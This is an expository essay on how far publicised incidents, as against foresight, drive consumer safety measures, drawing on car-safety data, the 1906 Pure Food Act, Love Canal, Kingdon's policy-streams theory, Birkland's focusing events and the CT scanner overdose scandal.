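# How far incidents, rather than foresight, drive safety in consumer technology

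## What counts as an incident, as anticipation and as a safety measure

A safety measure is a product feature, company practice or legal rule meant to reduce harm to users or bystanders. Examples include seat belts, child-resistant caps, tests on new drugs and age limits on social media accounts. Many of these measures appeared, or became compulsory, after a harm that made the news. A common explanation is that the harm caused them, because public anger over deaths finally made a legislature or company act. A rival explanation is that doctors, engineers and officials usually knew of the danger beforehand and often had a remedy ready, so the disaster only sped up the response. Which explanation is right matters most for products whose potential harms are so large or so rare that no smaller accident would come first as a warning.

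Scholars have repeated the first explanation more often than they have tested it. Carpenter and Sin (2007), in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, called it a commonplace that new regulatory statutes follow crises, tragedies or scandals, and noted that almost nobody had examined the claim empirically. Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017), in *Recalibrating risk*, gave counterexamples. Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy perhaps produced no significant change in US regulation, and Congress set up the Acid Rain Program of 1990 without any preceding crisis. Their own case studies cover oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crashes. Because they chose cases in which some new regulation typically did follow, the studies can show how governments respond to a crisis but not how often they respond.

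Another difficulty is that "safety rules follow disasters" can be true of the law and false of the technology. US carmakers first offered factory-installed lap belts in 1956, as an option on some models, according to Kahane (2015), in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, a study for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car-safety regulator. Federal safety standards for new cars date from 1968. The largest jump in lives saved came when state laws of 1984 to 1988 prompted millions of people to wear the belts their cars had had for years. Mashaw and Harfst (2017), in *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference*, found that since about 2000 NHTSA has largely required equipment that carmakers were already fitting, or planning to fit, in substantial numbers.

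### Incidents, publicised harms and steady harm

An incident is a particular event, or a short run of events, in which a product did harm, such as a house fire or a contaminated batch of medicine. A publicised harm is an incident, leak or scandal that reached wide public attention. Many incidents never become publicised harms because only the family and the insurer hear of them.

Political scientists have a narrower term, the focusing event. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) uses Thomas Birkland's definition. The event must be sudden and relatively rare. It must cause harm, or reveal possible harm, to a definable place or group, and the public and policymakers must learn of it at almost the same time. Birkland calls such events *potential* focusing events because it is hard to tell in advance how much attention one will get.

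Statistical harm is steady harm that is visible in counts of deaths or injuries and does not come from a single event. According to Kahane's figures, 28,183 people died in cars and light trucks on US roads in 1960. Probably few of those deaths made the news outside the town where they happened.

A measure is anticipatory only if somebody adopts it before the harm it addresses has occurred in use. A safety measure can therefore follow an incident, precede any harm, or respond to a death toll that officials have watched for decades. Seat belts introduced when crashes already kill tens of thousands of people a year are not anticipatory, even if no particular crash prompted them.

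Near misses are the hardest cases to classify, because existing definitions of "incident" contradict one another. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), written for the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, reserves "incident" for events that lead to actual harm and puts near misses under "hazard". The US aviation rules in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, define an incident as an occurrence *other than* an accident that affects or could affect safety, so an event that kills a passenger is not an incident. The University of Cambridge's *Accidents and incidents*, a safety guide for its departments, uses the word for both harmful events and near misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which compares reporting systems in nine safety-critical settings, treats the degree to which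 a risk has materialised as one of seven design choices for such a system.

The OECD usage suits a question about causes because it separates events that hurt someone from events that could have. But it classes a rule that follows a near miss as anticipatory, even though a frightening event prompted the rule, so some cases are credited to foresight. Under the Cambridge usage, those cases would count as responses to incidents.

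A leaked document is a publicised harm if it reveals injuries and the press covers it. Carpenter and Sin list works of journalism and research among the events that scholars credit with new laws, such as Ralph Nader's report on car safety and Upton Sinclair's *The Jungle*, which helped the US food and drug law of 1906 pass. The date of publicity can mislead. If a company memo written in 2015 leaks in 2021, the publicity dates from 2021, but the company knew of the hazard six years earlier. If the memo describes a danger that has not yet hurt anyone, a rule that follows the leak is anticipatory, as is a rule that follows a near miss.

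A disaster in another country counts as an incident. The sedative thalidomide caused thousands of birth defects in Europe and Australia, and a country that tightened its drug laws in response was learning from harm, even if none of its citizens had suffered. DeLeo and colleagues note that the experience of nearby jurisdictions can influence policy in this way.

A rising death count is statistical harm at first, but it can come to count as an incident. DeLeo and colleagues see no sharp line between a focusing event and what political scientists call indicators, the statistics that document a problem. When the numbers rise quickly, as in the swine flu pandemic of 2009 and the Ebola epidemic of 2014, they can put a problem on the political agenda much as a sudden disaster does. Perset and Aranda allow for this by including a "series of events" in their definition. A workable rule is to count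 the harm as an incident if people at the time could identify a particular event, batch or period of a few weeks, and as statistical if they could identify only a trend in the figures.

### The five stages of a safety measure

A safety measure usually passes through five stages, which can be years apart. The table shows these stages for an invented example, a portable electric heater that starts fires when it falls over. The remedy is a tilt switch that cuts the power.

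| Stage | What it means | The heater |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard known | Someone able to act on the danger has described it | Fire brigades report the problem in 1988 |
| Remedy invented | A working design or procedure exists | An engineer builds a tilt switch in 1992 |
| First sold | Customers can buy a product that has it | One maker fits the switch in 1997 |
| Widely adopted | Most new products have it | Half of new heaters have the switch by 2007 |
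| Required by law | Nobody may sell a new product without it | A statute takes effect in January 2013 |

Suppose that in 2011 a heater without the switch tips over and starts a fire that kills five children. The newspapers run the story for weeks, and parliament passes the statute the following year. The fire could fairly be said to have produced the law, but it had no part in the first four stages, and by 2011 70% of new heaters already had the switch.

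The counterfactual test of what the fire achieved is whether, and when, the safety measure would have come without it. Suppose the share of heaters with a switch had been rising by five percentage points a year and would have kept rising without the law, reaching 80% in 2013 and 100% in 2017. The law then adds switches to 20% of heaters in its first year, 15% in its second, 10% in its third and 5% in its fourth, which adds up to half of one year's sales. If instead the share had stayed at 70%, because the remaining customers always buy the cheapest model, the law adds switches to 30% of heaters every year for as long as people buy heaters. The two estimates differ only because they assume different trends without the law, and nobody could observe which trend was right.

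In practice, safety measures don't always follow this order. Mashaw and Harfst describe a period, from 1966 to about 1974, when NHTSA's rules sometimes required innovations that carmakers had no plans to develop, so the law came before the product. Even after a measure becomes law, most products in use may still lack it. Electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, was on every new US car by 2012, but Kahane estimates that only 20% of cars on the road had it that year.

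### The legal tools

"Required by law" covers several different arrangements, and some of them act before a sale while others wait for something to go wrong.

Premarket approval bars the sale of a product until an authority has accepted evidence of its safety. Medicines are the standard case. According to the Cry Wolf Project's *Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, the 1938 act was the first US law to require that drugs be tested before sale.

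A performance standard sets the result a product must achieve in a test and leaves the design to the maker. The US side-impact standard for cars, for example, includes a crash test, and manufacturers improved their results with stronger structures and padding.

A voluntary standard is a specification that firms choose to follow, usually written by an industry or standards body. Under the US consumer product safety statute, published on GovInfo, the Consumer Product Safety Commission must rely on a voluntary standard instead of writing a mandatory one if the voluntary standard would adequately reduce the risk and firms are likely to comply. If a household product has no federal rule, the industry may therefore have dealt with the hazard first.

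A recall is the withdrawal or repair of products already sold, after someone finds a defect. Mashaw and Harfst report that in recent years the US has had more vehicles under recall than new vehicles sold, but that recalls have no demonstrable systemic effect on road safety.

Product liability is the duty of a manufacturer or seller to compensate people injured by a defective product. Rose-Ackerman (1994) points out in *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts* that courts apply it after the harm and one case at a time. But the prospect of a claim may also influence a design beforehand. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces European rules from 1985 and covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026.

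### Testing what the incident changed

Since nobody can rerun history without the incident, the counterfactual test depends on indirect evidence. Four questions help, and each has a weakness.

1. Did anyone know of the hazard before the incident? If experts had already described it, the incident revealed nothing new to them, though it may have informed everyone else. Knowledge alone proves little, because people can know of a danger for a long time and do nothing.
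2. Was the remedy already on sale? If it was, the incident cannot have caused the invention. It may still have created most of the demand.
3. Did adoption speed up afterwards? This needs figures from before the incident as well as after it, since a feature that was already spreading will look like a response to whatever happened last. There is an opposite error too. Manufacturers sometimes fit a feature because they can see a rule coming, so high adoption on the day a law takes effect doesn't prove that the market would have got there alone. Mashaw and Harfst are suitably careful on this point, and write only that many of the technologies NHTSA required "may well" have become nearly universal anyway.
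4. Did places without the incident act too? This is probably the most informative of the four, because it comes closest to a control group. If several countries adopted the same measure within a few years and only one of them had the disaster, the disaster looks less important. However, news crosses borders, and the other countries may have been reacting to the same event from a distance.

If a given safety measure had never existed, another would probably have taken its place. Kahane, discussing his own estimates, points out that if there had been no seat belts or similar measures and deaths had kept climbing, the public might have demanded stricter licensing or lower speed limits, and some people might have avoided driving at the riskiest hours.

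### Counting laws, features or lives

Even with good answers to those questions, how much of safety comes from incidents depends on whether we count standards, technologies or lives saved. US car safety has unusually good data, and these counts differ widely there. Kahane's study reviews 26 federal standards. The Regulatory Review's *Safety Standards Make an Impact* (2015) counts 31 types of technology in the study that reduce deaths. The study estimates that vehicle safety technologies saved 613,501 lives between 1960 and 2012.

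Those lives are spread very unevenly across the standards. Seat belts account for 329,715 of them and frontal air bags for another 42,856. Kahane groups both under standard No. 208, so one standard out of 26 accounts for about 61% of the lives. An upgrade to the rear-impact test for fuel systems had saved only 26 people by 2012, partly because few cars on the road had it yet. If a scandal had produced the fuel-system upgrade and slow statistical work had produced the belts, each would be credited with one law, but the statistical work would have saved more than 12,000 times as many lives.

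Lives saved are the measure that matters most, but they are the hardest to assign to a cause. Kahane's total includes people saved by equipment that carmakers installed before any standard applied, and by improvements that no standard ever required. Better door locks saved 42,135 people, but it isn't obvious whether to credit the law, because manufacturers generally introduced them in the 1960s under industry standards that the government later wrote into federal law. With the state belt laws, counting new features would miss most of the gain. The number of lives saved per year rose from 4,835 in 1984 to 11,292 in 1988, mainly because people began to wear seat belts they already had.

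Estimates of lives saved depend on the method. Kahane's model starts with recent fatal crashes and estimates how many more people would have died as safety technologies are removed from the car one by one, newest first. Removing them in a different order would give the same total but could change how many lives are credited to each technology. For 2012, the model estimates that seat belts saved 15,485 lives, while NHTSA's official figure, which is based only on what would have happened if nobody had worn a belt, is 12,174.

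Vehicle technology also only partly explains why US roads became safer. Deaths of car and light-truck occupants per mile travelled fell by 81% between 1960 and 2012. Kahane attributes a 56% cut in risk to the vehicles and belt use, and a 57% cut to everything else, including better roads, emergency medicine, campaigns against drunk driving and a smaller share of young drivers.

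## The case that publicised harm drives safety

The usual story about safety rules is that a dramatic event exposes the dangers of an unregulated market, the public gets angry, and elected officials respond with regulation. Carpenter and Sin's *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* calls this the tragedy narrative and quotes the political scientist Lawrence Rothenberg, who summarised it in roughly these terms. Rothenberg treats it as an alternative to the theory that industries obtain regulation for their own benefit, and finds it in earlier work by the American scholars Marver Bernstein and Anthony Downs.

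Bernstein (1955), in *Regulating Business by Independent Commission*, argued that regulatory agencies have a life cycle: they are created during a burst of public demand for reform, then drift towards the industry they oversee as the public loses interest. Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, described a similar cycle in public attention. At first only some experts or interest groups worry about a problem. Then a dramatic series of events alarms the public, who are briefly confident that the government can fix it. Interest declines as people gradually learn what a fix would cost, and as newer problems arise. But the agencies and programmes created during the excitement almost always survive, so a few months of public anger can have much longer-lasting effects.

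Downs also thought that conditions are usually far worse before the public notices a problem than by the time it does. If he was right, public outcry can't explain all of the improvement, because something else must already have been helping.

### Why safety would wait for a disaster

For consumer products, the argument in its strongest form has five premises:

1. The cost of a safety measure falls on a few organised firms, while the benefits go in tiny amounts to a great many people.
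2. The public and its legislators can attend to only a few problems at a time.
3. Events with identifiable victims win that attention more easily than statistics do.
4. Firms gain little by removing a danger that buyers cannot see.
5. It is easier to prove that a product is dangerous after it has hurt someone.

If all five are true, firms will not supply the measure unprompted, and the legislature will not require it until some event makes voters care enough to outweigh the firms' lobbying.

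The invented heater with the tilt switch shows how lopsided the politics can be. Suppose the switch costs $3 and four firms sell two million heaters a year between them. Requiring the switch would cost each firm $1.5 million a year, which is plenty of reason to hire a lobbyist. Suppose also that the switches would prevent ten deaths a year in a country of 20 million households. If each life is worth $10 million, the annual benefit is $100 million, against a cost of $6 million. But the benefit is only $5 per household, so hardly anyone will travel to a hearing to support the measure.

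The political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits are concentrated or dispersed, according to Contemporary Thinkers' *An Introduction to the Work of James Q. Wilson*. When costs are concentrated and benefits dispersed, as with the heater, someone has to mobilise people who were not paying attention. Wilson called this entrepreneurial politics, and it was unexpectedly powerful in the US between 1966 and 1994. In a book review, the Boston College political scientist Melnick also stressed the role in safety regulation of policy entrepreneurs in Congress, usually allied with public interest groups. So a disaster may lead to safety regulation only if a politician or campaigner is ready to use it.

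The premise about costs does not hold when every firm must fit the switch, because they can all raise their prices together. A firm that already fits it may welcome a rule that raises its competitors' costs.

### Attention, victims and cascades

There is some direct evidence that governments act when public concern is high. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) compared public concern about issues in the US with changes in government organisation, and found that organisational activity peaked when concern was greatest or just after. The timing fits the tragedy account, although officials and the public could both have been reacting to the same underlying problem.

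Psychologists explain part of the pattern by the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind. It can make people too cautious after an accident. But Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2009) point out in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* that it can also lead to inaction, because a danger with no memorable example is easy to ignore.

The best-known evidence on how people respond to victims comes from charity experiments. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Sympathy and callousness*, paid 121 people at a university in Pennsylvania $5 each to fill in an unrelated survey, then invited them to give some of the money to Save the Children. Those who read facts about hunger in Africa gave $1.17 on average, while those who saw a picture and short description of one girl gave $2.83. The researchers also taught half of the participants that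 people tend to give more to a single identified victim. Those participants gave $1.36 after seeing the girl and $1.26 after reading the facts, so the lesson reduced giving to her without noticeably increasing giving in response to the facts.

This finding has not held up well. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a register of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the study, in which Maier and colleagues found no support for the effect. *The identifiable victim effect* (Lee and Feeley, 2016) pooled 41 studies and found a correlation of only 0.05 between identifying the victim and helping, which explains about 0.25 per cent of the variation in helping. When Maier and colleagues reanalysed those studies to allow for journals' preference for positive results, the correlation fell to 0.002. The related claim that people help less as the number of victims grows has somewhat better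 support. *Helping one or helping many?*, a meta-analysis of 95 samples totalling 13,259 people, found a negative effect of group size.

So the premise about named victims is weak if it means that a name and a photograph reliably increase donations. But the tragedy account only requires that an event get more coverage and political attention than a steady death rate does, and small gifts to charity are a poor test of that.

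*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) describes how attention grows after an event. When a few people say publicly that a product is dangerous, others who know little about it may take that as evidence and repeat it, which is an informational cascade. People who have doubts may keep quiet to avoid looking callous, which is a reputational cascade. The more people talk about the danger, the more easily examples come to mind, and the more plausible it seems. Kuran and Sunstein call the combined process an availability cascade, and the people who try to start one availability entrepreneurs.

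Kuran and Sunstein's main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State beside a dump where a chemical company had left more than 21,000 tons of waste. In 1978 stories in the local newspaper alarmed a resident, Lois Gibbs, who went door to door with a petition and later appeared on national television. The state moved 239 families out, and in 1980 President Carter ordered the relocation of 700 more. That year Congress passed the Superfund law, which provided $1.6 billion over five years to clean up waste sites. Yet when Kuran and Sunstein wrote, nobody had proved that the contamination posed a significant risk to anyone, and follow-up studies by the state health department had found no abnormal health trends.

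If Kuran and Sunstein are right, proven illness at Love Canal cannot explain the law, and publicity looks like the cause. But the Environmental Protection Agency was already drafting a law on abandoned dumps before the 1978 coverage, so the publicity helped the law pass but did not start it. Kuran and Sunstein also chose Love Canal to illustrate a costly mistake. The case shows that a cascade can lead Congress to act, but it is little evidence of how often this happens.

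### Hidden dangers and late proof

If buyers cannot tell a safe product from a dangerous one, a careful firm cannot charge more for its care, and a careless firm can undercut it. *The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform* (Law and Libecap, 2006) quotes an 1885 speech in which a member of Congress made this point. A customer who buys a shoe with a paper sole will discover this by wearing it and can punish the seller, but only a scientist can detect many of the things that manufacturers add to food.

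Firms have some reason to protect their names. Law and Libecap mention Heinz and the National Biscuit Company, which built brands on a reputation for quality. But reputation seems to protect customers poorly from hazards they cannot trace. A 1977 article on drug regulation, archived by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, noted that drug makers generally made bolder claims and disclosed fewer hazards in Latin America than in the US, where their promotional material had to meet federal standards.

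The premise about proof rests partly on the arithmetic of rare harms. Suppose a medicine seriously injures one user in 10,000. A trial on 1,000 people has about a 90% chance of showing no such injury. Once a million people have taken the medicine, about 100 will have been injured, and doctors may notice if the injury doesn't look like a common illness. Public use can therefore supply evidence of rare harms that no affordable test could have. This applies much less to hazards that show up in a laboratory, such as a heater that catches fire whenever it falls over.

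### The rival explanations and the 1906 Act

Disasters play a smaller part, or none, in other theories of regulation. The public interest view is that reformers get rules passed because markets fail to protect consumers. The capture view is that firms seek rules that handicap their competitors. A third is that officials want larger agencies and journalists want more readers, so they stir up alarm together. Law and Libecap tested all three on the Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906, which gave the US government unprecedented authority over interstate trade in food and drugs.

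Food and drink producers had commercial reasons to support regulation. In 1886, dairy farmers obtained a federal tax on margarine of two cents a pound, plus $600 a year from each manufacturer. Makers of baking powder from cream of tartar and makers of a cheaper kind based on alum each called the other's product dangerous. Distillers of straight whiskey wanted labelling rules that would hurt the cheaper blended kind. Rules presented as safety measures can therefore come from commercial rivalry, even when nobody has been poisoned.

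But the same rivalries between food producers blocked a general law for years. A pure food bill passed the Senate in 1892, but producers of cottonseed oil, which other firms were mixing into lard, had their representatives stop it in the House. The deadlock broke only after *Collier's* magazine ran Samuel Hopkins Adams's articles in late 1905 on the alcohol and opiates in patent medicines, and Upton Sinclair's *The Jungle* described Chicago meatpacking in 1906.

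To measure the effect of the publicity, Law and Libecap compared two Senate votes. In March 1903, 32% of senators voted to consider a very similar bill. In February 1906, 71% voted for the bill that became the Act. Senators in 1903 were significantly less likely to vote yes if their state had a large patent medicine industry or made blended whiskey, but neither link was significant in 1906. Support had become significantly stronger in states where the Women's Christian Temperance Union, which campaigned against alcohol, collected more in dues. Senators from states that made straight whiskey favoured regulation both times.

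Law and Libecap conclude that producers, consumers and officials all shaped the law, and that the press influenced its timing. This is sensible, but the statistical evidence for the press's influence is weaker than it looks. A link that is significant in one year and not in another may not have changed. If the two votes are treated as independent, the changes in the estimates for patent medicines and temperance dues are not significant at the usual threshold. The blended whiskey estimate changed a lot, but it rests on only six senators from three states. By 1906 President Roosevelt was also pressing his party to support regulation, though Law and Libecap attribute that to *The Jungle*. The history of failed bills is stronger evidence for the role of the press.

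Two further facts limit how much can be attributed to the publicity. Nearly every state passed a pure food law between 1880 and 1900, before the famous exposés, although half of those laws named no agency to enforce them. The 1906 Act also never brought patent medicines under control, though they had done much to provoke the outcry. A 1912 amendment required officials to prove fraud, and many sellers were fly-by-night businesses. Weingast (1978) proposed a model that would explain such a failure, in which an agency serves the wider public while the issue sways votes, then producers dominate it until voters take an interest again.

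### Disasters that lead to no law

The tragedy account usually rests on a list of laws, each with a disaster before it. Such a list proves little, because accidents can precede most laws by chance. If well-publicised accidents in an industry happened at random, once every two years on average, and had no influence on legislation, about 78% of new laws would still have at least one accident in the three years before them. A historian looking for the cause of one of these laws could therefore usually find an accident to credit, even though it had no effect.

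Many disasters probably lead to no new law. One reason may be that attention runs out. In an excerpt in The Monkey Cage's *Mass Shootings, Gun Control, and Short Attention Spans* (2012), the political scientist Danny Hayes describes how news coverage surges after a shooting, then inevitably declines unless new events keep journalists interested. Institutions can also stop a proposal while people still care. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* includes a study of the US based on the idea that public priorities carry through into policy less where institutional friction is high, which roughly means that a proposal has more hurdles to clear. The policy window, the short period in which a prepared proposal can become law, may close before it clears them.

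None of this refutes the tragedy account, because disasters could make laws much more likely even if most disasters do not lead to one. If 5% of disasters led to a law within three years, and a law followed in only 1% of comparable periods without a disaster, disasters would make a law five times as likely, even though 95% of them led to no law in that time. Researchers would need a full list of disasters, including the forgotten ones, to compare what followed them with what happened in quiet periods, because neither percentage can be calculated from a list that starts with the laws.

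Disasters are rarely sufficient for new laws, and they are not always necessary, since Congress set up the Acid Rain Program without a preceding crisis. A case can still be made that a safety law is much less likely to pass without a publicised harm when organised firms would bear the cost and the danger is hard to see.

### What the view predicts at each stage

The account makes stronger claims about some of the five stages of a safety measure than about others. It fits easily with experts having known of a hazard for years, since Downs's cycle begins that way. It is harder to reconcile with a remedy that spreads widely before anyone outside the industry has heard of the danger.

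| Stage | What should happen if publicised harm drives safety | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard known | Experts may know early, but little changes until the public hears | Expert warnings alone regularly lead to action |
| Remedy invented | Firms put little effort into remedies for hidden dangers until a scandal | Working remedies usually exist well before the publicity |
| First sold | Firms sell the remedy early only if buyers can see the danger and will pay to avoid it | Firms often sell remedies for dangers that buyers cannot see |
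| Widely adopted | Adoption stalls at a low level, then jumps after the publicity | Adoption rises steadily and the publicity leaves no mark on the trend |
| Required by law | Similar bills fail before the publicity and pass soon after it | Laws pass as often in quiet periods, or places without the publicity act just as soon |

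## The case that the remedy usually exists before the incident

People who reject the tragedy account usually argue that a disaster cannot explain where a remedy came from if an engineer had built it, or an official had drafted the rule, years earlier. Two different views build on this argument. On the trigger view, an incident gives politicians a reason to pass a proposal that specialists had already prepared. On the industry-first view, engineers, buyers and fear of lawsuits produce most safety before any scandal, and lawmakers later write into law what firms already do.

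### Proposals that wait for a problem

The trigger view owes most to the American political scientist John Kingdon, whose 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* tried to explain why governments take up some ideas and ignore others. Signé (2026), in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, describes the three streams of activity in Kingdon's theory, which run largely independently of each other:

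- The problem stream contains the conditions that people want the government to deal with, such as fires caused by heaters.
- The policy stream contains proposals, such as a draft rule requiring tilt switches.
- The politics stream contains elections, lobbying and changes in the public mood.

Kingdon thought that proposals often originate separately from the problems they might solve. In the extracts that make up the University of Utah's *Garbage Can*, Kingdon notes that people sometimes promote a solution because it would protect their job or enlarge their department. Researchers, congressional staff and budget officials try out ideas on each other over lunch, in papers and at hearings. Kingdon compared these ideas to molecules in the primeval soup before life began. Many fade, and supporters go through a long process of "softening up", in which they introduce bills, amend them and introduce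 them again.

A policy window opens when the three streams come together. Either a disaster or a change of government can open one. Policy entrepreneurs, Kingdon's term for people who spend time and money promoting a favoured proposal, try to present it as the solution to whatever problem has just attracted attention.

In the invented heater example, an engineer built the tilt switch in 1992, and the fatal fire came in 2011. Suppose that in 2003 officials drafted a rule requiring the switch but could not get parliament to consider it. The fire would explain why the law passed in 2012 rather than later, but the law's requirement for a tilt switch instead of, say, a warning label would come from the earlier draft.

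One weakness of the theory is that a historian can see that a law passed and infer that a window must have been open. A window explains a law only if we can identify the window without knowing whether the law passed. Loose definitions make the circular inference easier. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis found 334 articles from 2014 to 2022 that applied Kingdon's framework, but they quote a complaint in an earlier review that researchers shared the framework's vocabulary but not its definitions.

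### How Birkland tested the effect of disasters

Kingdon thought a disaster could sometimes push every other subject off the agenda. Thomas Birkland, whose definition of a focusing event appeared earlier, tested this more systematically in *After Disaster* (1997). He compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, using news coverage to see whether journalists noticed an event, hearings to see whether Congress did, and testimony to see which groups turned up and what they wanted. Starting with disasters also avoids the mistake of starting with laws and looking for a disaster before each one. However, these sources measure attention, which can increase without making anyone safer.

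Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, reports that most focusing events change which issues dominate discussion in their field, and that interest groups then often try to widen the issue or contain it. Whether a policy window opens depends, in Signé's summary, on how interested the public already was, how clear the causes and harms are, and whether organised groups are ready to act. DeLeo and colleagues report later research suggesting that one-off events tend not to open these windows and that accumulated experience matters more. They also warn that a new law does not prove anyone learned from the disaster, since many such laws just give more money to existing programmes.

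Birkland's book contrasts the Exxon Valdez oil spill with the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. The tanker ran aground in Alaska on 24 March 1989 and spilled nearly 11 million gallons of oil. Congress had failed for fourteen years to agree on legislation about cleaning up oil spills, but outrage at the highly visible damage ended the deadlock, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania in March 1979, killed and injured nobody. Birkland argues that it had less concrete results because its effects were intangible and the politics were already highly polarised.

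The votes after Three Mile Island, which Kahn (2007) lists in *Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts*, fit this description fairly well. The accident had some effect, but Congress rejected the strongest measures. Support among poll respondents for building more nuclear plants fell from 57% a month before the accident to 46% a month after it. Yet in June 1979 the House of Representatives voted 235 to 147 against blocking operating licences in states without an approved evacuation plan. In November it rejected a six-month moratorium on new construction permits by 254 to 135. On the same day it passed an amendment, by 217 to 161, requiring the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to report which reactors complied with specific safety rules. The Commission also made its own changes, such as requiring plants to notify it immediately of events.

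Kahn also tested whether disasters make individual representatives more willing to vote for regulation, by comparing fifteen votes that followed Three Mile Island, Love Canal, the Bhopal gas leak, Chernobyl and the Exxon Valdez with other environmental votes. On average, representatives were less likely to support the bills tied to disasters, although liberal members from the Northeast were the most likely to become more supportive.

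This result seems to count against the idea that a disaster wins over reluctant legislators. But Kahn acknowledges that environmentalists may propose more aggressive bills after a disaster, which would lower support even if every member had become more sympathetic. Kahn also used a list of key votes from the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group, which left out at least one easy win, a 350 to 10 vote for more money to train nuclear inspectors. The result is therefore poor evidence that disasters put legislators off regulation. It is compatible with the trigger view, since a disaster could matter mainly by getting a proposal to a vote.

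### Safety before any scandal

In the industry-first view, politics matters much less. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, argue that firms would often make their products safer even if injured customers could not sue, because sales may fall if a product hurts people and may rise if buyers think it is particularly safe. Much of the evidence for this view concerns cars. Mashaw and Harfst describe the US car-safety regulator as, among other things, a "codifier of industry practice". Testing laboratories and insurers may also press firms to act before anyone is hurt.

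The evidence on lawsuits is mixed. Polinsky and Shavell report that product liability led to no measurable increase in safety for any of the several widely sold products that researchers had studied. Their conclusion is controversial, and Goldberg and Zipursky replied to it in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* (2010). Research on inventions is also mixed, according to the review in Galasso and Luo's *Risk-Mitigating Technologies* (2019). Among large US manufacturers in the 1980s, higher liability insurance costs were associated with more spending on research. But when the US suppliers of polymers for medical implants faced a sharp rise in liability risk, they restricted supplies, and innovation in implants fell.

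The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* (2012) argues that a well-functioning market produces an efficient level of safety without any liability law, but only if consumers know the risks of what they buy. They often learn those risks because somebody has been hurt. If sales of a heater collapse after a fatal fire and the maker then adds a tilt switch, an incident drove the change even though no legislature was involved. Polinsky and Shavell also think market pressure is weaker for products that few people buy, and it doesn't protect strangers, such as people who live beside a chemical factory and buy nothing from it.

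A safety measure introduced before any scandal may still be a response to harm. A firm might fit a safety switch, for example, because it has quietly settled several claims for burns. Outsiders who knew of no scandal would mistake this for foresight.

### What happened after the CT scanner overdoses

Most of the evidence so far concerns laws. Galasso and Luo instead examined invention and adoption, using a scandal over CT scanners, which combine X-rays from several angles into detailed images of the body. In October 2009 a Los Angeles medical centre disclosed that incorrect scanner settings had exposed more than 200 patients to up to eight times the normal dose of radiation. Journalists covered this and other overdoses extensively.

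Galasso and Luo estimated the effect on inventions by dividing patents for radiation-based diagnostic devices into two groups and comparing how each changed after the scandal, a method known as difference-in-differences. The safety group covered ways to control or protect against radiation and to detect malfunctions, and the other group covered everything else. Patenting in the safety group rose by more than 100% relative to the other, and the two groups had not been diverging beforehand. Applications to sell new radiation devices also increased, mainly for products with prominent safety features.

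One of the main remedies was a "long-shelved technique" for reconstructing images, which allowed much lower doses but was slower and produced poorer images. Manufacturers had preferred another method for 30 years. Other remedies, such as alerts and notifications, did not depart much from existing technology. Publicity may therefore have changed what engineers invented less than it first appears, which makes this case weaker support for the tragedy account. Hospitals did become more likely to replace or upgrade their CT systems, and their use of high-radiation procedures fell sharply after 2010.

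The overdoses therefore did more than speed up a trend. They made safety worth paying for, so manufacturers went back to an idea they had left unused. Galasso and Luo's theoretical model suggests that a scare is most likely to increase innovation overall when existing products are much less safe than science already allows. If firms have already used most of the available knowledge, a scare may mainly reduce investment in the riskier products.

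### Harms that never happened

Supporters of foresight also argue that histories of safety leave out most of foresight's successes, because historians have much more trouble finding them than finding responses to accidents. A heater fire that kills five children leads to newspaper stories, an inquest and perhaps a statute, while an engineer who notices the danger in a prototype and changes the design may leave only a line in a drawing office's records.

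Suppose a group of new products has 100 hazards. Firms remove 60 before anyone is hurt, and the other 40 go on to injure people. Publicised incidents lead to remedies for 30 of those. Foresight then accounts for 60 of the 90 remedies, or two-thirds. If a historian finds all 30 remedies that followed incidents but only six of the 60 early design changes, foresight will appear to account for six of 36 remedies, or a sixth.

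This is a good reason to distrust the tally in a list of famous disasters, but we can't work out the true proportion from it because we don't know how many early design changes the historian missed. Some of the 60 hazards might also never have hurt anyone even without a precaution, and the absence of injuries doesn't show which precautions were needed. Better evidence would come from rejected prototypes, minutes of standards committees, and comparisons with similar products sold without the precaution.

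### Does a proposal that waits count as foresight?

One objection to the trigger view is that a remedy protects nobody until it is adopted. In the heater example, where tilt switches would prevent ten deaths a year, 140 people would have died while the proposal waited fourteen years for a disaster. The specialists foresaw the danger, but the political system did not act. The industry-first view faces a similar objection. Mashaw and Harfst think the long delay over airbags shows that deferring to the industry's timetable may well have led to avoidable deaths.

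Supporters of the trigger view can reply that the waiting proposal still mattered. In *Lessons of Disaster* (2006), Birkland lists existing policy ideas among the conditions for turning attention into policy, along with media coverage, advocacy groups and an issue that matters to much of the public. If a workable standard takes three years to write and public interest lasts one year, a disaster that happens before a draft exists may lead to no standard or a hasty one. In that case, the law needed both the draft and the disaster, so it makes little sense to assign each a percentage of the credit.

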